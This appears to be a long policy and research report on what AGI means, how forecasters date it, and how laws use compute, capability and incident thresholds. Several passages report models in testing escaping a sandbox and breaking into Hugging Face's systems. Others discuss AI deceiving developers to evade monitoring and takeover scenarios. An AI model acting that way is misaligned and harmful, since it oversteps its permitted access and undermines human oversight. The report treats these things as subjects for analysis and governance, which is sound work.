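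A third remark was that general agents could handle only tasks in which errors do little harm, and could not operate independently. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident also makes it harder to distinguish capability from power, because the models gained power that nobody had decided to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a sandbox that models can escape is a badly designed environment, which is what they want people to fix. That is fair, but it means that keeping power away from AI gets harder as capability rises, so the two are less separate than the essay implies.

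None of this weakens the main claim. Agents passed these marks at different times, with no agreed moment of arrival, which if anything supports the claim.

### Paid work as a moving target

The definition in OpenAI's charter also has the problem that Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised, that people move to other work as machines take over tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that "humans are a moving target", add that automated tasks lose value and so can drop out of "most economically valuable work".

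Suppose an economy spends $60 billion a year on paperwork and $40 billion on everything else. A new AI system does all the paperwork better than people do, so it outperforms them at 60% of valuable work and meets the definition. Competition then cuts the price of paperwork by 90%. The same amount of paperwork now costs $6 billion, and customers spend the remaining $54 billion on other things, such as nursing and building. Paperwork is now 6% of the economy, so the system no longer meets the definition, although it is just as capable as before.

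The outcome depends on demand. If customers responded to the lower price by ordering ten times as much paperwork, paperwork's share would stay at 60%. The definition could also refer to the jobs of a particular year, so that a system that once met it would always meet it, but the result would then depend on the year chosen.

The objection also assumes that workers will have other jobs to move into. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra's release, Benjamin Todd argues that an AI able to do almost everything people can do would be less like a tool and more like an expansion of the workforce. Such a system could also do the new jobs that workers moved into. Narayanan and Kapoor are describing a period in which AI still has large gaps in its abilities, and one of their main disagreements with Todd is over how long that period will last.

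### A direction that became a location

Helen Toner's 2026 case against the term is milder and more historical. She compares AGI to a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at its centre. This vagueness did no harm when AI was still far from all of them. In the early 2000s, AI systems each did one thing, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam, and "AGI" was a useful term for something much more general.

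Today's AI systems meet some people's definitions of AGI but fall well short of others'. Toner imagines a conversation in which one person uses the term to mean o3 with access to tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third a conscious machine that works like a brain. All three think they are discussing the same thing. She would have dropped the term as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way that no earlier AI had been.

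The replies to Astra support her argument. Agüera y Arcas and Walsh could agree on every benchmark score and still give opposite answers, and Brockman himself could not say which of three models had crossed the threshold. She proposes naming specific milestones instead. She would keep "superintelligence" for now because AI is still far enough from it for the word to indicate a direction. Her reasoning implies that the word will stop being useful as AI gets closer. AI already proves theorems that most mathematicians cannot, so "superintelligence" may soon become just as confusing.

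### Scores and levels

Some researchers accept that AGI is vague and try to make it measurable. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, uses a well-educated adult as its standard and bases that standard on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and divides those into narrow ones such as memory for associations. The score gives ten of the broad abilities equal weight. GPT-5 scored 57%, with results that Todd summarises as near-human in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but very low in speed and memory. In August 2026 the project's website still listed no model later than GPT-5.

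Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which Shane Legg and colleagues proposed in 2023, rate breadth and skill separately. A system is "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile. Superintelligence outperforms everyone. The levels compare systems with people who have the relevant skill, because those are the people employers hire. According to Todd, a 2025 update placed current systems at "emerging", one step below competent. On this scale, the dispute over Astra narrows to which level it has reached, and Agüera y Arcas and Walsh could both be right.

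Todd also gives a reason for drawing a line at the human level. He thinks definitions should pick out important concepts. AI with narrower abilities than people makes them more productive, as earlier technologies did, while AI that matches them at almost everything could act independently and speed up research, including research on AI. Calling today's systems AGI weakens warnings about AGI, because people will see ordinary life going on and conclude that it was never a big deal. Goertzel, by contrast, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Todd's reason is the better one if the last few human advantages are what keep growth and research at their present pace. If AI can transform both while it still lacks some human abilities, the human level has no special importance, and Todd allows for that possibility. He too would prefer more precise terms, and advises anyone who hears "AGI" to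 ask for a definition.

A graded score avoids some of the criticism. It requires no date of arrival, and the rise from 27% to 57% shows progress that a verdict of "not yet" would hide. It also shows where a system is weak. But the total can hide the unevenness that caused the problem. A system that scores 70% in each of ten abilities gets the same total as one that scores 100% in seven and zero in the other three. If one of those three is long-term memory, the second system may do an afternoon's work very well but still be useless as a colleague. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, and an employer who cared mostly about memory would not rank these two systems the same.

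Developers can train for the tests behind a score, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about behavioural definitions applies to scores as much as to thresholds. Todd suspects that even a system scoring 100% would not be AGI, because some abilities are hard to test. The levels have a similar weakness, as nobody has settled how many tasks make a "wide range". Employers and ministers also cannot tell from either scale what to do differently when a system moves from 57% to 70%, or from emerging to competent. They would need evidence of how the scores relate to the work that AI completes.

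## Forecasts of the date of AGI

Published forecasts of the date of AGI range from 2027 to the next century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but much of the spread arises because they were asked about different events, or about the same event in different ways.

### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They ran the survey in autumn 2023, and a journal published the results in October 2025. They used two wordings to ask when AI would outperform people at everything.

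One version of the question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both versions, respondents were told to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what was feasible rather than what had been adopted.

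The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. Yet the forecast dates for the two were more than sixty years apart in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents may also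 have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or have overlooked the instruction about adoption. The last explanation is plausible, because Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment", which the survey's wording rules out.

Forecasts also depend on the format of the answers. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probabilities. Counting from 2023, the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away (2040) with fixed probabilities and 34 years away (2057) with fixed periods. Sarma and colleagues put framing effects within a definition at ten to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gap here. Nobody knows which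 format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight, and their 2047 forecast is a compromise between the two.

Some of the survey's other forecasts now look inaccurate. Respondents put the 50% date for AI solving long-standing open problems in mathematics 27 years away, around 2050, but AI produced the Navier–Stokes proof in 2026. A 50% date allows for an earlier arrival, so one miss doesn't discredit the survey. But the forecasts were also unstable. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. Sarma and colleagues cite evidence from a small set of past predictions that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked, and the 2023 survey's date of 2047 was 24 years ahead.

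### How Metaculus settles the question

Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, uses lists of tests to decide whether AGI has been achieved. Its two main questions are *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which opened in January 2020, and a stronger version, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Each question has four tests, and a single system has to pass all of them.

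| Area | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, from a former chatbot contest | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams |
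| Mathematics or code | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test, from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

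The weaker question's tests are described as easy for a typical college-educated person, in a passage quoted in *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*. The stronger question's tests only have to be possible for some people, according to a copy of that question on another platform, Manifold, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

In October 2025 the forecast was 17 October 2027 for Anthony's question, the weaker of the two, and June 2033 for the stronger one. Between July and October 2026, Metaculus showed 3 September 2027 for the weaker question, with a middle range from September 2026 to November 2029. For the stronger question it showed November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. By early December 2026 the stronger forecast was 15 April 2030, more than three years earlier than it had been about fourteen months before. The weaker forecast had moved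 only six weeks earlier in most of a year, although AI had improved a great deal.

The details of the weaker tests may explain this. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had passed three of the four tests, with only the Atari game remaining. He credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, but Metaculus requires a single system to pass all four. The system must also have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which companies rarely disclose. In the conversation test, a judge can identify many chatbots by asking for something their developers forbid. The date therefore depends partly on whether anyone prepares and documents a system for these tests, and on how strictly Metaculus applies its rules.

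A system could also meet the criteria without bringing the change that people cared about. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous* describes a hypothetical developer giving GPT-5 extra training on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be a single system that could explain its reasoning, as the criteria require, but it would probably be worse than before at unrelated tasks. Longterm Wiki relays a similar warning that a system might pass every test in the stronger question and still not act independently enough to replace workers. Conversely, a system that did all the world's office work but couldn't assemble a model car would not meet the stronger question's criteria.

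Sarma and colleagues think forecasting platforms generally tend to give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions, because platforms can only use criteria narrow enough to check, and narrow targets are easier to reach. A question with fixed wording is more useful for tracking changes of opinion, because changes in the forecast can't come from changes in the wording. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

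### An expert panel and the AI Futures Project

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a standing panel's forecasts from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panel members predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so the outcome depends on a vote even though the criteria are fairly precise.

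The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The panel's superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, also gave an 80% chance, but expected it in 2047. The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so AGI becomes more likely than not only after that date.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published much earlier dates for two other targets in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company has if it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

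| Target | What AI has to outperform | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Professionals at the 90th percentile, in all mainly non-physical occupations | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | The best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (Lifland and colleagues) | Top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

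The definitions can explain why a superhuman AI researcher might arrive before the panel's AGI, since AI research is only one occupation. But they can't explain why Lifland and colleagues give top-expert-dominating AI roughly even odds of arriving by a date more than twenty years before the panel's. That target is harder than the panel's, because top experts are better than professionals at the 90th percentile. The panel's conditions on price and sale, and the time a majority might need to agree, could account for a few years of the difference. Most of the rest must be disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

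New evidence may explain some of the change in the forecast. Shortly before the November forecast, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Their simple extrapolations now put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, as it would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

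The panel answered half a year before METR made its estimate. The panel's experts may have been too cautious even then, because a new model had almost reached their forecast for the end of 2026 on one measure of the length of tasks AI can complete before the survey closed.

### Disagreement about the world

Sarma and colleagues find that people still disagree substantially even when they share a definition and the same information. Researchers with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues trace this to three questions: whether current methods can produce general capability, how quickly AI will change the economy, and how fast capability will grow once AI does much of the research.

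In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about an explosive improvement that would make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at no more than about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

A shared definition of AGI would not settle Kokotajlo and Erdil's main disagreement, which is over whether software alone could greatly speed up AI progress. Even with a fixed supply of computers, better AI could find more efficient ways to do AI research, which would produce still better AI. Kokotajlo thinks this loop would probably speed up progress a lot. Erdil doubts there is enough evidence to be confident that it would last long.

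Other forecasters fall between them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat under 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, as Lifland and colleagues define it, will arrive in 2027. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

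The difference between 20% and 50% may matter less for policy than it seems. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that a serious plan is needed at either figure. Sarma and colleagues compare the situation with defence planning, in which officials prepare for plausible, serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are.

### Milestones more specific than AGI

Toner advised naming specific milestones instead of AGI. Forecasters already use one such milestone, fully automated AI research, but the definition of a superhuman AI researcher depends on a choice that no company is likely to face. The definition of an automated coder, a narrower milestone, has the same problem. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

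Forecasters look at how much faster AI makes engineers, what share of research tasks it does and how quickly new models improve. A few companies hold most of this evidence, and engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues want companies to track automation in a standard way, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. They also suggest that planners revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. A company could tell with some effort whether this had happened, but a government would have to rely on what the company disclosed.

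A second milestone is AI as adaptable as people, which is close to Chollet's definition. Outsiders can test adaptability on one new task at a time, as ARC-AGI-3 does with small games, though even there Astra's results can be disputed. To confirm that AI had reached the milestone, they would have to test it on many kinds of work.

These two milestones could arrive in either order. Kokotajlo expects automated research first, after which weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would disappear quickly. Someone who thinks AI must learn as flexibly as people do before it can take over research would expect the reverse.

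In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a completely self-sufficient AI population as a third milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. These AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres, and eventually new science as materials ran short. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

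She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. She also wanted a milestone that exposes disagreement. People who say AGI is already here may think they agree with her until they hear this forecast, which she expects many of them to find crazy.

Nobody can run the test directly. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research and robots are common, but no one is sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. Outsiders can still observe robots, mines and chip factories much more easily than research inside an AI company. The milestone also depends on deployment, since people might still run a power station that AI could run. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects AI and chip companies to automate as soon as they can,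 and anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about substance. She warns against waiting for the milestone before taking precautions, because AI could take control while it still relied on people for physical work.

### Why GDP may move too late

Forecasting GDP is another way to avoid arguments over what AGI means. Statistical agencies publish GDP figures regularly, so people can check a growth forecast every year, but they can't fully check a forecast of AGI by 2045 until AGI arrives or 2045 passes.

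Kokotajlo made the strongest case against this in a 2020 essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that the important date for preventing a catastrophe is the point of no return, when people lose the ability to change the outcome, and that this could come years before economic growth accelerates. Mowshowitz likewise separates the point of no return from other events that people call "timelines", such as AI's effects on the physical world or a visible takeover.

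Suppose a company fully automates its AI research in October and loses control of a much more capable AI the following March. Until then, its AI systems have mostly written software and run experiments inside the company. Even if this work added $100 billion to the annual output of a $30 trillion economy, GDP would be only about 0.3% higher, a change easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. The first official GDP estimate for January to March would come out after the company had lost control.

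GDP might fall after an AI takeover. One Metaculus question is meant to allow for this by having forecasters predict when world energy consumption will first exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year. Energy use could soar if AI built its own industry while the human economy collapsed, but the increase would come too late to help prevent the catastrophe.

GDP could also lag behind AI capabilities without any catastrophe. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun but expect it to affect growth only with "long and variable lags".

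Christiano has long expected AI to visibly speed up economic growth before it becomes transformative. He reasons that slightly less capable AI would already be very useful, so companies would deploy it widely. In 2018 he described a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

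Christiano also treats AI revenue as an earlier signal. In 2023 he described the slow view as one in which AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. Suppose someone instead expects a sudden jump when annual AI revenue is anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a jump, a third of those cases are ruled out, and at $100 billion two thirds are. A critic could object that the decisive AI will work differently from today's models, so their revenue is no guide. Christiano replies that the sudden view still implies that today's kind of AI won't transform the economy first, and rising revenue makes that less likely.

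His expectation doesn't fully answer Kokotajlo, because it concerns the order of two growth rates, and people could lose control before output reached either one. He gives one chance in three that superintelligence will arrive within a year of his November 2026 interview. That would leave no time for output to double over four years beforehand, so GDP would provide no warning.

Kokotajlo's objection applies less to narrower economic measures. In August 2026, he and his co-authors looked to AI revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers as new ways to forecast automated coding. The main evidence for the November forecast was AI's effect on the pace of research at one company, which is close to a measure of productivity and can change long before national output does.

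How much warning people need also depends on the decision they are making. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI can do, because dangerous abilities can matter before many people use them. They think workforce policy can respond to observed changes in jobs and productivity.

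## Laws and policies that depend on a threshold

A law that applies only to some AI systems needs a trigger, a fact that brings its duties into force. Officials should be able to observe the trigger, it should come before the harm, and companies shouldn't be able to avoid it easily without becoming safer. The trigger in the AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI was hard to observe, because the companies had no agreed way to check whether a system was AGI, and open to manipulation, because each company could gain by bending the definition.

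California has put similar criteria into law. *California SB 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law covers them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The list doesn't include whether developers can game the definitions, although gaming is a serious weakness of the trigger California chose.

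### Training computation as a trigger

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in basic operations such as multiplying two numbers. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. The threshold in SB 53 is ten times higher.

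| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | All work meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | The original training plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| Other conditions | None, but the European Commission can also designate models below the figure | The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
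| Who can change the figure | The Commission | The legislature, which receives the department's recommendations |

The AI Act's drafters treated computation as a rough measure of what a model can do, not as a danger in itself. *Recital 111*, which gives the reasons for the rule, calls it "one of the relevant approximations". The recital acknowledges that people may learn the full range of a model's abilities only after its release, but computation can be estimated much earlier. Developers have to reserve computers long before a large training run, so they can predict whether they will meet the threshold. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it.

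The prediction takes only simple arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each piece of text the model learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

Outsiders often lack these inputs. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, listed 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but labelled many of the entries speculative because developers had disclosed so little. It estimated that training one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. Officials who can demand records are better placed, if they have the staff to check them. Stan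 (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

California's revenue condition is easy to check, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. It is meant to spare smaller companies, and lawmakers raised it from $100 million to $500 million while debating the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors and trains a model with 10²⁷ operations before it has any sales. It would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. But it would not have to publish a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments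 until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

### How computation drifts from capability

A fixed amount of computation produces more capability each year because developers find better training methods. If these methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2025 could be matched with 1.5 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 0.75 × 10²⁵ in 2027. The 2027 model would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so it would not trigger the presumption.

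The largest models, by contrast, are being trained with more computation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its median projection that the computation in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 21-fold in two years. It estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10²⁶ operations, and projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 projection ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. For the EU's threshold, which is lower, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028, which would be a lot of work for a unit of 36 people.

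Whether a computation threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as those models improve. But better models elsewhere don't make an older model any safer if the concern is a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon. A threshold for that purpose should fall as the computation needed for the dangerous ability falls, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

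Political pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to lighten the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the law, but in April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

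Companies can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more computation when the model runs. Both laws count fine-tuning, but that only partly solves the problem, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore reach about 9.1 × 10²⁵ after fine-tuning, still below California's threshold, even if fine-tuning had given it a dangerous new skill.

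Computation at the time of use is a bigger gap. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best one. None of the legal regimes that *Beyond Training* compares imposes a duty based on this computation. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same trained model, so the difference between them shows how much the way a model is run can affect its performance.

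Because of these problems, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is fair when a threshold alone decides which models are regulated, but the EU's threshold only creates a presumption. A developer above it can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Officials can therefore use computation to decide which models to examine first. California has no way to designate a dangerous model below 10²⁶ operations, although SB 53's preamble states that smaller developers' models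 may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### AGI and superintelligence in policy

US lawmakers have used both terms, but so far have attached few consequences to them. In September 2025 the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" by three characteristics:

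- It can work autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended settings and towards broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly let it escape human control.

A system that "can easily be modified" to have all three characteristics would also count. This is a much lower bar than the one Genewein and colleagues set. The second characteristic is close to Google DeepMind's definition of AGI, so a system that DeepMind would classify only as AGI could be superintelligent under the bill if it also had some ability to alter itself. Lawyers could also argue at length over the meaning of words such as "potentially" and "plausibly".

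In practice they would have little reason to, because the bill's duties apply to any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it meets the definition. Its developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the model's weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

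The department would help Congress assess how close the tested systems were to superintelligence, but the bill gives nobody the job of declaring that it exists. The department would also draw up options for government control, including nationalisation, to use if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". An advantage of this wording is that officials could act before the threshold was crossed. However, they would have to rely on a forecast, and the last section showed that well-informed forecasters can disagree widely.

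AGI also appears in an enacted statute. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual US defence authorisation act, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Its tasks include a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and an analysis of adversaries' efforts to build them. The section does not define AGI, although it does define "innovation ecosystem".

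The missing definition does little harm here because the committee's duties don't depend on whether anyone thinks AGI has arrived. It had to start by a fixed date, and it must meet every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. A committee can work out roughly what to study from a vague term. The missing definition would have been a serious defect if the same section had required the Pentagon to disconnect its AI systems once an adversary achieved AGI.

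The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) goes further than either text. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports developing it. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon among the first supporters, so the wording appealed across political lines.

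The statement doesn't say who would decide whether a project counts as developing superintelligence, or whether scientists have reached a consensus. It is a declaration of a few lines, not a draft law, and its stated aim is to make growing opposition widely known. A law based on it would need a different trigger, because a ban on development has to apply before the system exists, when nobody can test whether it outperforms all humans.

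For this reason, proposals for international agreements use computation as the threshold instead, but they disagree about the amount. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals. Four specify the amount of training computation above which they would prohibit a model, and their limits differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest would ban new models trained with less computation than some already on sale in 2023, while the most permissive would have allowed every model on Epoch AI's list.

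### Thresholds for one danger

Companies' safety policies use another kind of threshold, based on a single dangerous ability. OpenAI's policy, for example, has a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which Astra reached. This level covers models that may be able to break into well-protected systems through unknown flaws without step-by-step human guidance.

This threshold is far more specific than AGI because it states an action, a kind of target and how much help the model may have. Before release, testers can build a well-defended network, give the model access to it and see what happens. They don't have to decide how many occupations count as "most", or whether a model that can't learn from experience is general. The result also helps developers choose a precaution, such as the limits OpenAI put on Astra's hacking abilities, whereas a finding that Astra was AGI would not have suggested any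 particular safeguard.

The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting where security specialists argued that definitions built on benchmarks are poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They wanted policy to focus on systems that can automate much of research and development, operate on their own for long periods or shape military outcomes. These descriptions are still broad, but each is closer to something a tester could check.

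Even a narrow threshold leaves some ambiguity. If a model breaks into a protected network once in fifty attempts, a cautious tester would say it has the ability, because an attacker can try fifty times, but a company eager to sell the model might call the success a fluke. The company usually writes the threshold, runs the test and decides what to do about the result, so it can choose the interpretation that suits it.

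SB 53 lets large developers choose their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but they must publish how they define and assess them and how they use outside evaluators. They must follow what they publish, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false statements about these risks. But it sets no minimum standard for the thresholds, so a developer could openly choose one so high that none of its models would reach it, and the main consequence would be criticism.

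The law also has a third trigger, the "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Incidents are easier to recognise than abilities, but some of the harm has usually happened by then. The definition is also narrow, because loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, no one appears to have been hurt. An escape that injures no one would have to qualify in another way. For example, it could qualify if a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

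SB 53 covers developers according to how much computation they use, ties precautions to capability thresholds that the developers set themselves, and requires them to report incidents to the state quickly. This is sensible because a company can know before training how much computation it will use, but it can know its model's abilities only after testing and an incident only after it happens.

### Economic triggers

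Policies for workers can use figures that statistical agencies already publish. Anthropic has sorted economic policy proposals by how severe AI's disruption proves to be, starting with those that may be worth adopting even if the effects on jobs stay modest. A legislature could write a scheme like this into law by passing the stronger measures in advance, with automatic triggers that start them only when the data reach a stated level.

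Unemployment benefits are the simplest case. Suppose a law adds 13 weeks of benefits when the average unemployment rate over three months is at least one percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. If the low was 4% and the last three months were 4.6%, 5.0% and 5.4%, the average is 5.0% and the extra weeks begin. They stop once the average falls below the threshold. Officials don't need to establish whether AI, a recession or a trade dispute caused the job losses, because people out of work need the money whatever the cause.

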